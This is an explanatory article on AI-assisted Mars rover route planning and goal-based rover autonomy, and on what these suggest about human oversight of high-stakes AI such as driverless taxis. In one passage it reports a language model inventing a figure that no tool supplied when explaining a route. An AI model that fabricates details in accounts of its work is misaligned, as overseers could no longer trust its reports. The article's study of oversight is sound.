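The simulation used a virtual copy of Perseverance, which JPL calls a digital twin. This is separate from the physical twin rover that JPL drives on Earth. Engineers checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the kind of readings the rover reports about its own state. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

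Anthropic says Perseverance's team uses this simulation every day, so it was probably Surface Simulation (SSIM), which JPL's *Vandi Verma* describes as the daily check on commands for Curiosity and Perseverance.

The 500,000 variables sound like very thorough testing, but the number counts readings, not different ways the drive might go. Thousands of readings about motors and temperatures could all look normal on a simulated slope that is firmer than the real one. Judging from how each safeguard works, different problems would come to light at different stages:

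| Problem in a proposed route | What would most likely catch it |
| --- | --- |
| A command that the flight software cannot accept | The simulation |
| A slope too steep for the rover | The simulation, if the elevation model is accurate |
| A boulder too small to see from orbit | AutoNav, during the drive |
| Loose sand that looks firm from orbit | Planners with pictures from the rover, or slip limits once the wheels are already slipping |
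| A safe route that is longer than it needs to be | Planners, if they look for a shorter one |

Sand is the most worrying of these, because it has trapped a rover before and the automatic checks are weakest against it. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports who drew the keep-out zones for the two drives.

### "Without the input of human route planners"

When JPL announced the drives in January 2026, it wrote that the AI had created the route "without the input of human route planners". On 10 December it had written more mildly that generative AI "can assist rover planners". Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers reviewed Claude's plans and found that they needed only minor changes. Where the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side, ground-level pictures showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the planners divided the route more precisely than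 Claude had.

These statements are compatible if JPL was describing only the first draft. No planner placed the waypoints in that draft, but people had supplied the model with their driving experience beforehand, and they changed its route before uplink. The phrase "without human route planners" is therefore misleading if applied to the route that Perseverance followed.

The two organisations also disagree about what data Claude had. JPL writes that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. According to Anthropic, Claude had not seen the ground-level images that led to the change at the corridor. Anthropic's account is more likely to be right, because it is more specific and JPL's own description of the analysis mentions only orbital images and slope data. If so, Claude had less information than a human planner would have had, which makes the small number of changes more impressive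 but also means Claude had no close view of the ground where the sand was.

Some news reports credited the AI with more than JPL had. Kuthunur (2026), in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, called the drive "fully planned" by AI and wrote that the routes needed no manual input. Astronomy's headline, *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain*, suggests that the AI that planned the route also drove the rover.

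Claude produced the waypoints on Earth but did not drive Perseverance, which carried them in its memory. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December (sol 1707) and 246 metres on 10 December (sol 1709). The second drive took two and a half hours, at about 98 metres an hour, close to AutoNav's average of 93. JPL's published Caspian replay of that drive confirms that AutoNav was choosing the path. If Claude had placed a waypoint behind a boulder that was invisible from orbit, AutoNav could have gone around it.

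### How much two drives can prove

The drives showed that a general-purpose AI model, not designed for driving on Mars, could produce a route and working commands for a rover nobody can repair. Experienced planners were willing to send them after making small changes. The drives also added 456 metres to the rover's progress.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often the method would fail. If it failed on three drives in ten, it would still succeed twice in a row about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). The successes also don't show that the draft routes were safe as Claude wrote them, because planners had corrected them and AutoNav could avoid rocks during the drive. Nobody knows what would have happened at the corridor without the planners' change.

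Neither organisation has published a controlled comparison between the model and human planners. JPL could make one from its archive by giving the model and several planners the same data for, say, 100 earlier drives, and asking other planners to judge the routes without knowing who had drawn them. The engineers would have to keep those drives out of the material they gave the model, or it might repeat the route people had chosen. A harder problem is that the archive holds slip measurements only for ground the rover crossed, so if the model chose a different way, nobody could be sure how the wheels would have behaved there. The comparison could still show how often each route needed correcting and how long that took.

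JPL ran a similar test on old data before it let the rover correct its own position. A route is harder to score than a position because there is no single right route, but JPL has the data and is used to testing with it.

Anthropic writes that the engineers estimate Claude "will cut the route-planning time in half" and make the journeys more consistent. The claim about time also needs caution, because it is a forecast and Anthropic sells the model. JPL's announcement does not repeat it, although JPL also had an interest in good publicity, as it was promoting a new centre that seeks partnerships with AI companies.

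The time saved would depend on how long people spend checking the route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner takes 80 minutes to draw a route and 20 minutes to check it, for a total of 100 minutes. With Claude, preparing the data might take 10 minutes and reviewing the route 40, which would cut the total in half. If the review took 70 minutes because the planner had to work out why each waypoint was there, the saving would be only 20 minutes. Even with a saving, the shift might not get shorter if other teams were still preparing their commands.

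More consistent routes would help only if they were also good, because a model could consistently underestimate the danger of a certain kind of sand.

### Checking a language model and checking a scheduler

The On Board Planner's developers wrote its procedure, so they can test each part of it and trace the cause of a strange schedule. Claude's behaviour depends instead on a vast number of values set during training, so nobody can check it this way or look up the rule that put a waypoint in a particular place. Claude may also draw a different route when given the same images again.

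A route from Claude, unlike the scheduler's timetables, is available on Earth before the drive, as a short file that people can read, plot on a map and simulate, so engineers can reject a bad waypoint without understanding how Claude chose it. JPL's researchers applied the same principle when they let a neural network suggest which of AutoNav's paths to check first but kept the original safety check.

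This works only to the extent that the checks catch errors. AutoNav's safety check did not depend on the neural network, but the final check of a route across sand is largely a planner's judgement, which the model's proposal may influence. A planner who starts with a plausible route may look mainly at that route instead of examining all the ground, as they would have to with an empty map.

Asking the model to explain its route would help only if the explanation were reliable. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations with JPL's arrangement reversed. A conventional planning program chose the route for a simulated Moon rover, and a language model answered scientists' questions about it. They argue that people are more likely to trust a language model in this role because it does not influence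 the program's decisions.

They wrote 115 questions, such as how much time the rover would have to spare, and asked the model each one four times. When GPT-5.4 could rerun the planning program and search mission documents, it scored 90.9% for keeping to the information they contained. Without those tools or any instructions, it scored 26.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 added more invented detail. In its answer about spare time, it attributed 1.4 hours to one part of the route, a number that no tool had supplied.

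The 90.9% score comes from another language model acting as judge. On a sample of 50 responses, the judge agreed with the researchers' labels 87.8% of the time, so the score is a reasonable but inexact guide. The answers were least consistent on the questions a reviewer would most want to ask, about how the program worked or why the path took a certain turn. When asked each question four times, GPT-5.4 chose the right tools and settings in 46.8% of runs, but did so all four times for only 41.9% of questions.

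These results concern explanations of another program's route, where the researchers could check each statement against that program's output. This check isn't possible when a model explains a route it drew itself, so planners at JPL would do better to check the waypoints against the terrain than to rely on the model's reasons for them.

### Keeping review careful when most routes are good

As the model improves, reviewers find errors less often. If one route in 50 had a serious flaw and a planner reviewed three routes a week, the planner would see a flawed one about once every four months, after approving dozens of good ones. Judging by studies of people who supervise automation, the planner's attention would probably slip.

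Perseverance's planners have some protection against this because they know the rover well, a bad drive has serious and very public consequences, and they have to deal with the result the next morning. But a team that has lost many of its members is also under pressure to use the time saved for other work. Anthropic lists less training time among the benefits, but this could become a problem. The planners who corrected the route at the corridor had learned to judge ripples by drawing routes themselves. If new planners mostly approve routes, they may not learn to notice what is missing from one.

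JPL could find out by keeping a record of every proposed route. The record would need to include the draft, the version sent to Mars, the reason for each change, the time spent on review and what happened on the drive. Rejected drafts would matter as much as edited ones, since a count of successful drives leaves them out.

The change at the corridor shows how such a record could be useful. The model lacked information there, so the obvious remedy is to give it pictures taken from the ground. If planners kept making similar changes after that, it would mean the model was judging sand poorly. Changes that reflected only one planner's preference would not count against the model.

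The number of changes alone would be hard to interpret. If planners made five changes per route in the first month and one per route a year later, the model's routes might have improved, or the planners might have stopped looking closely. To tell these apart, JPL could have another planner draw the route for one drive in ten without seeing the model's version. It could also slip routes with known flaws into training exercises and count how many the reviewers caught. Both checks would take up some of the time the model is supposed to save.

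### Route-planning AI later in 2026

Ten months after the demonstration, people were still choosing the waypoints. When Perseverance broke the distance record in October 2026, NASA described AutoNav as plotting the rover's course between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth". That general description does not rule out occasional help from AI, but NASA would probably have mentioned regular use of a new planning tool in an article about how the rover had come so far.

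There is little reporting on later use. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported in August that NASA was testing a new AI tool for preparing routes, but this may refer only to the December 2025 drives. JPL's *Rover Operations Center* offers partners digital twins, mission-specific AI models and AI-assisted automation of operations, but gives no results for any of them.

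No technical evaluation has followed either. Maimone and colleagues describe the rover's driving up to December 2025, a period that includes both drives, but do not assess the AI's routes. In November 2026, Ho and colleagues still cited JPL's press release as their source for AI-planned drives on Mars. JPL may have tested the model further without publishing the results. It may also have had more urgent work, as the smaller team was still finishing tests of driving software that the rover had received in August 2025.

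The corridor exposed a weakness in judging from a picture how the ground will behave under the wheels, and researchers have meanwhile been working on it. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a model trained on Perseverance's drives. The researchers used pictures taken before the rover crossed a piece of ground, marked where its wheels later went, and paired each part of the track with measurements of how the rover and its suspension had responded. The model learned which kinds of ground had given the rover a rougher or smoother ride, without anyone labelling sand or rock by hand.

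A planning program then added the model's scores to its usual map, which rates terrain by its shape. This could help with ground that looks flat on a height map but is hard to drive on. The test with a rover on Earth did not show whether it does, because it took place mainly on flat ground with large rocks as obstacles, and a height map already shows large rocks.

*OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model without extra training. Someone describes in words what good ground looks like, and the model scores every pixel of a camera image against the description. The program turns the scores into a map of how fast the rover could travel over each patch of ground, and a conventional planner finds the quickest path. The researchers tested this on a physical rover indoors and outdoors, and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers over 200 artificial landscapes. Because the model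 scores the terrain rather than drawing the path, an engineer who disagrees with a path can check the map of scores to find the ground that the model misjudged.

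## Goals instead of daily plans: designs for missions with less contact

Some missions could not rely on a new plan from Earth every sol or every few sols, because the robot would be out of contact for too long or would not last long enough to wait for instructions. In tests on Earth, JPL has had scientists give a rover ranked goals and let the rover decide which activities will meet them. In one test, the rover took 6 simulated sols to finish a survey that JPL estimated would take 28 with Curiosity's methods. But it is hard for scientists to state their goals in advance, because they often work out what they want by talking to each other and looking at new data.

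### When a daily plan comes too late

A signal takes between about 33 and 54 minutes to reach Jupiter. A lander on Jupiter's moon Europa would also lose contact with Earth for about 42 hours at a time, because Europa turns once in each 85-hour orbit. R&D World reports that engineers wrote decision-making software to cover these gaps. A relay spacecraft could shorten them, but *Europa Lander Concept Redesigned to Lower Cost and Complexity* describes a version of the mission without one. If the lander's battery lasted 20 days, it would spend about ten of them out of contact.

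Mars rovers could lose some of their regular contact too. Several relay orbiters pass over at about the same local time each day, which makes planning easier. An orbiter on a different kind of path passes over at a different time each day, so its data may arrive too late for the next planning shift.

Using several rovers together could also require more people to plan their work. Radio signals reach the Moon in just over a second, so people could steer one rover there fairly directly. But if ten rovers each needed a six-hour planning shift like Perseverance's, they would need ten teams. *Limits to rover miniaturisation and their implications for solar system exploration* (2017) suggests automating navigation and arm movements for such a group, while people on Earth still choose the goals and analyse the science.

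### Telling a rover what matters

JPL called its project Self-Reliant Rovers. Gaines, Russino and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Reliant Rover Design for Increasing Mission Productivity*, use the term "campaign intent" for a set of goals and the relationships between them. They based it on three patterns in Curiosity's work:

- collecting several good examples of something, such as layered rock, until more would add little
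- repeating a measurement at regular times, such as checking the dust in the air every three hours
- repeating an activity as the rover moves, such as surveying its surroundings every 75 metres.

*Pathogen* (Russino, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) describes the program that turns these goals into a plan. Each goal has a priority and a number of points, called its utility. A higher priority always wins, so one top-priority goal worth 10 points would beat five second-priority goals worth 100 each. The program uses points to choose between goals of equal priority. Scientists can also give points for a combination, such as 10 for three pictures of layered rock and 2 more for a fourth.

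The program starts with an empty plan, tries many possible next activities, and then extends the most promising partial plans. For each partial plan, it calculates the most points the plan could still earn, and it drops any plan that can't beat the best complete one found so far. For example, if it already has a complete plan worth 500 points, it drops a partial plan with 200 points and at most 250 more available. The program can also return to an earlier choice and try something else, unlike Perseverance's On Board Planner, which places each activity once and never goes back.

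The rover can stop the search at any point and use the best plan so far, but the search finds better plans if it has more time. In one trial with ten targets, the best plan after 10 seconds reached six. After 30 seconds, the search had found a plan that reached all ten in seven sols, and after two minutes it had found one that took five.

Points did not work well for safety limits. The design gave a large penalty to any plan that broke a limit, but Russino and colleagues found that the program also needed separate rules to reject plans that let the battery run too low or skipped a communication pass.

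### Two plans for the same goal

An example with invented numbers shows what a list of goals can leave out. Scientists ask a rover to survey three outcrops, A, B and C, within two sols. C has the highest priority because it may contain clay. The rover may work for up to four and a half hours a sol, must keep its battery above 40%, and can send data to Earth on the first evening. Each survey takes an hour, as does driving 40 metres. The battery starts at 90%, loses 10 percentage points per hour of work and gains 20 points overnight.

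| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sol | A, then B (4 h) | C, then B (4 h 15 min) |
| Data sent that evening | A and B | C and B |
| Second sol | C (2 h) | A (2 h) |
| Distance driven | 120 m | 130 m |
| Lowest battery charge | 50% | 47.5% |

Both plans survey all three outcrops and obey every limit, so they get the same score. The priorities don't affect the score here, because they are used only to choose which goals to drop when there isn't enough time for all of them. But the scientists would reject plan 1 because they would not see C until after the second sol. If C did contain clay, they would probably want to spend the second sol studying it instead of surveying A.

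The scientists who tried JPL's system asked for this kind of preference, with the rover visiting high-priority places earlier if this did not add much driving time. A rule that allowed 10% more driving would select plan 2, which is about 8% longer. However, someone has to notice that the rule is missing, and an out-of-contact rover may carry out the plan before anyone on Earth sees it.

### Testing the Self-Reliant Rover

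JPL first demonstrated the system on its Athena test rover in a small outdoor test area. Operators chose one rock near the start and asked the rover to survey three places farther away. Scientists had marked examples of interesting rock in earlier pictures, and software on the rover used these to find similar rock at each new place. AEGIS also chooses rocks from a profile, but here each rock became a new goal that the planner had to schedule among the others. The rover made 15 extra observations. Gaines and colleagues estimate that ordinary commanding would have produced one observation and a first drive.

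The main test, in 2018, was a walkabout, a first pass over an area to decide which places deserve a closer look. Three planetary scientists from Curiosity's mission took part. JPL built geological scenes in its Mars Yard and treated each metre as eight to simulate a longer journey. The researchers based the contact times on the path of the MAVEN orbiter, which passes overhead at varying times of day. They met the scientists three times to collect goals and show results, and the rover worked alone between meetings.

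The rover surveyed all ten places the scientists had chosen, but not in the order it had first planned. It changed its plan when the scientists sent new goals, when its own software found something to follow up, and when drives took longer than expected. The scientists would sometimes have picked different observations, but they judged that the rover had surveyed every place well enough.

| | Curiosity's methods (estimated) | Self-Reliant Rover |
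| --- | --- | --- |
| Sols to survey all the chosen places | 28 | 6 |
| Places surveyed in one week | 3 | 11 |
| Sols with little progress | 32% | None |

The researchers assumed that a rover using Curiosity's methods could survey at most one place per command cycle and would need extra cycles to get around sand. They did not repeat the survey with those methods. The assumption was fair for Curiosity at the time, but a comparison with today's Perseverance would probably show a smaller gain, because Perseverance can already schedule its own activities and correct its position from orbital maps, as the Self-Reliant Rover was designed to do.

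The rover's own figures also make its performance look better than it was, because they combine several runs. The software was a prototype, and when it failed, the team restarted it from a saved point. The test therefore shows how much such a rover could do with working software, but not how reliable the software would be.

A rover that works alone for days must also be able to determine whether it can continue after something goes wrong. Curiosity has more than 1,000 fault monitors, and when a drive triggers one, the rover usually has to wait for people to investigate, even though the cause is often harmless. The Self-Reliant Rover compared its sensor readings with a simple physical model of itself to work out the cause. In early 2018, one of the test rover's front wheels rose off the ground on a steep slope, although every part was working normally. When engineers repeated the event, the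 software traced it to the middle and rear wheels and classified it as a problem that should stop the rover until people had studied it.

If a target lay in the middle of a sand trap, the planner still had no good way to decide to give up on it. It also tended to drop low-priority goals when it had too many, even if it could have reached them after the next uplink.

JPL has since ended the project. Its scientists thought the approach suited walkabouts and long drives. In both, people can study the results before the rover does anything irreversible, so a poor choice does less harm than it would when drilling a sample.

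### What operators work out by talking

For their 2021 study, Chan and colleagues interviewed ten Mars operators to learn how people might pass their intentions to a more autonomous spacecraft. Each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes. Six operators had worked on both Curiosity and Perseverance and four only on Curiosity. Seven of the ten were veterans. The researchers transcribed the interviews, sorted the comments by the kind of work they described, and kept only patterns that recurred in at least three planning situations.

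About 40% of the operators' comments in the analysis were about helping scientists and engineers understand and accept each other's needs. Another 31% were about keeping the team within its limits and deadlines, and 28% were about keeping everyone informed. One operator listened for requests that "sounded slightly contradictory" and raised them with the team. Another tried to predict arguments and suggest compromises early. The percentages measure what the operators talked about, which may differ from how they spent their time.

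Scientists became clearer about what they wanted as data arrived and they compared possible plans. Chan and colleagues argue that this conflicts with a common assumption in research on planning software, that people can fully state their intentions beforehand. A finished plan may record a team's compromise but not what each side gave up, which a rover would need to know if it had to change the plan.

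The researchers who studied Spirit and Opportunity's teams had proposed recording the hypothesis behind each observation. Gaines and colleagues agreed that operators need this information but did not give it to the Self-Reliant Rover. The rover could learn that scientists wanted layered rock, but not that they wanted to know whether a lake had formed the layers, so it would have no reason to stop for other evidence of a lake.

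In *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration*, Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues (2025) gave a rover hypotheses about how a field site had formed and instruments to measure what would distinguish them. They report more science from each command cycle. A rover like this can choose measurements that help decide between explanations, but people still have to think of the explanations.

Chan and colleagues also expect operators to trust software more if it assesses risks accurately and explains them clearly. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, because the interviews were about how people work with each other. There is more evidence for their prediction that missions would need specialists who could explain autonomous software to scientists. Perseverance's team created such a job in 2023, when it introduced the On Board Planner.

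### CADRE's three lunar rovers

NASA's next test of goal-based commanding beyond Earth will use CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration), a team of three small rovers built by JPL. Kanjumba (2026) explains in *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* that people will give the rovers an area to explore and leave them to organise the work. The rovers will elect a leader, divide up the tasks and change the plan together if one of them runs low on charge.

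They will map the surface with cameras and look below it with radar. JPL plans to run them at Reiner Gamma, a region with an unusual magnetic field, during the roughly 14 Earth days of daylight in one lunar day. Waiting a few days for instructions would use up a large part of that time.

CADRE was due to land in 2026, but its lander, IM-3, has not launched. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reported in October that the launch had slipped into 2027. Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) adds that the company building the lander is waiting to complete a relay satellite that will fly with it, and plans to launch the satellite in March or April. Both of the company's earlier landers toppled on landing, so the rovers may never drive, even if their software is ready.

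If they do, CADRE will mainly test whether robots can share work. It will be a much weaker test of whether they can judge what is scientifically interesting, because people have already chosen the area and the kind of map they want.

### A Europa lander without a mission

JPL engineers spent about a decade developing a partly autonomous lander for Europa, which probably has an ocean under its ice. *Testing a robot that could drill into Europa and Enceladus* (Krywko, 2025) reports that they tested it on a glacier in Alaska. Kevin Hand, who led the work, called it "a pretty mature concept".

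NASA had already backed away from the Europa mission, according to Gizmodo's *NASA Pulls the Plug on Europa Lander*, and has shown no sign of reviving it since. The engineers now hope to send the lander to Enceladus, an icy moon of Saturn. The US planetary science plan for 2023–2032 ranks a mission to orbit Enceladus and then land there as the second-highest priority for a new large mission (Cowing, 2025, *Enceladus Orbilander Flagship Mission*). But the plan also lists a cheaper series of flybys in case NASA cannot afford to start that mission.

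Europa Clipper should enter orbit around Jupiter in April 2030 and begin its close flybys of Europa about a year later. Its findings could strengthen the case for a lander, but nobody has yet had to decide how much scientific judgement to give a robot on an icy moon.

### How much to leave to the robot

Gaines and colleagues write that they are "by no means attempting to remove human operator involvement". They want people to give broader guidance that stays useful when nobody knows exactly where the rover is or what it can see. The case for this is strong when the robot would otherwise sit idle. A Europa lander that waited through every loss of contact would waste half its life, so even a mediocre choice of activity could be better than none.

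Scientists have good reasons to stay involved, though. Discoveries change what they want to know, and goals written beforehand can't take those discoveries into account. Even in a week-long survey, scientists sent the Self-Reliant Rover new goals partway through. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) points out that operators also judge whether later parts of a route will be safe, as well as reacting to trouble.

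On Mars, where people can usually reply within a sol or two, these reasons favour giving the rover goals for surveys and long drives but letting people decide what to do with the results. The three scientists in the Mars Yard suggested combining the two by telling the rover where to be when a good chance to communicate came up, so that they could direct the next observations themselves.

A Europa lander could not always wait for that chance, but its team could tell it to use only part of its energy and sampling capacity during each period without contact, and save the rest until people had seen what it found.

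## What carries over to other high-stakes uses of AI

Most machines that make risky decisions work closer to people than a rover does. A driverless taxi shares the road with them. An AI agent, a general-purpose model that carries out long tasks by itself, may have access to the same files and systems as a company's staff. Four practices from the Mars missions could be useful in such places:

- People choose the purpose and set the limits, and the machine chooses within them.
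- The machine gets more freedom in steps, and people write down beforehand what would make them take it back.
- Operators can replay the machine's decisions to find out why it made them.
- The machine has a safe state to stop in, and it can get there without asking anyone.

Mars makes all of these easier. A stopped rover is usually safe, although Spirit was not when it got stuck in sand at a bad angle to the winter Sun. Nobody is near enough to get hurt. Experts have hours to review a plan before the rover receives it. The software on board does a few narrow jobs, and results come back almost every day. Other settings may lack some or all of these conditions.

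### Mindell and Shneiderman on autonomy and control

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that people remain involved in how capable machines operate. Mindell had worked with deep-sea robots and studied aircraft, military drones and spacecraft. In all of these fields, people who seemed to be out of the picture were mostly still involved, but from another place or at another time. For example, a programmer decides months in advance what a robot submarine should do when it loses contact.

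Mindell rejects the idea that machines naturally progress from human control to remote control and then to full autonomy. The Apollo lander could have touched down on the Moon automatically, but on all six landings the commander took over part of the steering near the surface, while the computer turned his stick movements into engine firings.

Part of Mindell's argument is nearly impossible to refute, since somebody always built the machine for a purpose. His prediction that people will stay involved while such machines are working is more useful. Perseverance fits it well, but driverless taxis are a harder case. Mindell was sceptical of Google's plan for cars that gave passengers no way to take over, yet that project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo still employs people to help its cars remotely, so Mindell was right that people would remain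 involved, but each of them now serves dozens of cars.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is more concerned with what people can control than with how many of them remain. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he criticises an older ten-level scale on which every step towards automation takes some control away from people. He replaces it with two scales, one for automation and one for human control. An airbag has high automation and almost no human control, because nobody could react in time, while a piano is the reverse. A digital camera can be high on both, since it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer frames the picture, checks the result and overrides the settings if necessary. Shneiderman thinks designers should usually aim for this combination.

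The On Board Planner is a good example of how human control and automation can both be high over a whole sol, because people can fix the few times that matter to them and leave the rest open. The old scale, on which more human control means less automation, still applies to individual decisions, such as when scientists fix an observation at noon.

Perseverance's team has to control the rover by writing limits before the sol begins, and learns afterwards whether they were good ones, whereas a photographer can look at a bad picture and take another. People who oversee very fast software are in the same position as the rover team, even if the software runs nearby.

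### What happens to the people who must step in

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic warning about this kind of supervision, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers who consider people unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designers could not work out how to automate (quoted in Inner Airmanship, 2018).

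These are often the hardest tasks, and operators get less practice at them. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) describes two further problems from Bainbridge's paper: physical skills deteriorate without use, and people need time to switch from watching a process to controlling it. Bainbridge noted that control-room operators in her day came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

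Monitoring an automated system also takes skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for. In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that the next generation of operators would not have the skills these plants relied on. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice at stepping in.

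Doctors may already have shown a version of this effect. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI to point out growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the drop. Still, these were experienced doctors, and three months is a short time to lose a skill.

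Attention can slip even faster. In an experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were worse at catching its failures than people whose system alternated between good and bad performance. Relying on a system that had seemed dependable was reasonable because they had other work to do, but it also caused them to miss its failures.

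A US National Academies committee examined these problems in *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a report for the Air Force. The committee, chaired by former Air Force chief scientist Mica Endsley, expected AI to need human partners for the foreseeable future because AI copes badly with situations outside its training. But the committee doubted that people could fill this role just by watching. They would need to understand what the AI was doing, predict what it would do next, know when to trust it and be able to take control in time. The committee listed 57 objectives for further research.

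Shneiderman dislikes the word "teammate" for a machine because it can blur who is responsible. The committee agreed that people should stay in charge, so the disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects design. A team designing a tool will put most of its effort into controls and displays, while a team designing a partner will also ask what information about people the machine needs. The On Board Planner needed some of this information, in the form of priorities and permitted times.

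Mars missions avoid the worst case Bainbridge described. When Perseverance meets something it can't handle, it stops, and the people who take over have hours to study pictures before sending commands. They also stay in practice, because they still direct drives on ground that AutoNav handles badly and sometimes must return to fixed-time sequencing. This practice is mainly a by-product of gaps in the automation, and it will shrink if software such as the route-drawing model fills them.

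### When a second look helps

Many rules for high-stakes AI require a person to review its decisions. Whether this helps depends on how good the reviewer is compared with the machine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results when people were better at the task than the AI, and worsened results when the AI was better.

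A reviewer who improves an AI's accuracy can lower the accuracy of a better AI. Suppose an AI gets 95% of cases right, and a reviewer corrects half its errors but also spoils 2% of its right answers. The reviewer adds 2.5 percentage points and loses 1.9, so accuracy rises to 95.6%. If a newer AI gets 98% right and the reviewer corrects and spoils answers at the same rates, the gain is only 1 point and the loss is almost 2, so accuracy falls to about 97%.

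This assumes that all errors are equally serious, which is far from true on Mars. A rover planner who moves a waypoint unnecessarily may make the drive a few metres longer, but one who misses deep sand may end the mission. Review can therefore be worthwhile on Mars missions even when most of the changes are unnecessary.

Errors in AI advice can mislead even trained reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors' diagnostic scores averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the doctors who received sound advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Examining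 real patients would perhaps have given them more reason to doubt the model.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct them, and the extra work made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. If a company makes it slower to reject an AI's work than to approve it, its reviewers will therefore probably approve more than they should.

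A breast-screening trial in Sweden, which used AI to direct radiologists' attention, had a more encouraging result. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results of the trial, MASAI, in The Lancet. The trial compared two groups of about 53,000 women each. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual. In the other, an AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read the riskiest. Radiologists still decided whom to call back. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which may mean that something was missed at the last scan, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the new method was at least as safe, and earlier results from the trial showed that it cut the reading work by 44%.

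MASAI did not test the AI without radiologists, so it can't show how much their review added. It does suggest that a few people can review many decisions if something points them to the ones that need their attention. Perseverance's planners make that choice themselves when they direct the part of a drive that they can see well and leave the rest to AutoNav. They also corrected the AI-drawn route where they had better pictures than the model. A reviewer with no extra information and less skill than the machine can add little beyond formal approval.

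### Driverless taxis with remote helpers

Driverless taxis rely on people much as Perseverance relies on rover planners. When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, such as roadworks closing its lane, it can send a question to a remote helper. The helper answers or suggests a path, but the car's software still steers and can reject the suggestion. In February 2026, Waymo told US senator Edward Markey that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars.

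| | Perseverance | Driverless taxi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How fast people respond | Usually by the next uplink, often a sol later | In seconds: Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, said in 2023 that its helpers answered over 98% of requests within 3 seconds |
| Top speed | 0.15 km/h | About 50 km/h on ordinary city streets |
| Who could get hurt | Nobody | Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers |
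| People per vehicle | About 20 in a planning shift for one rover | About one helper on duty for 43 cars at Waymo |

People who help self-driving cars remotely respond thousands of times faster than the Mars team, yet they are less able to prevent an accident. A car at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in 3 seconds, so if a child runs into the road, the car has to respond alone. Remote helpers deal mainly with cars that have already slowed down or stopped. Self-driving cars can still use the Mars practice of letting software choose within human limits, but people have to set those limits long before the trip.

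Stopping is also less safe for a car than for a rover. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked hard but struck her. The taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over, so the taxi moved again and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is normally sensible, but here it made her injuries worse. A rover can respond to a very wide range of faults by holding still because this rarely causes harm. A taxi's software has to identify what has happened before it can choose a safe way to stop. Even a safe stop can obstruct others, as when stationary taxis got in the way of San Francisco's fire crews in 2023.

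One helper for 43 cars is enough only if the cars need help at different times. If each car needs a person 1% of the time, 3,000 cars will occupy about 30 of the 70 helpers on duty on average. If one car in ten needs help at once, there will be 300 requests for those 70 helpers. Many cars needed help at once in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for confirmation, and the company reported a concentrated spike in requests. Cars stood in the road while they waited, and Waymo suspended the service.

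Perseverance never competes with other rovers for its planners' attention, as driverless taxis do when many need remote help at once. A taxi company would have to test its remote helpers as a group under the worst such event it can foresee, and give its cars a way to move out of traffic when no helper responds.

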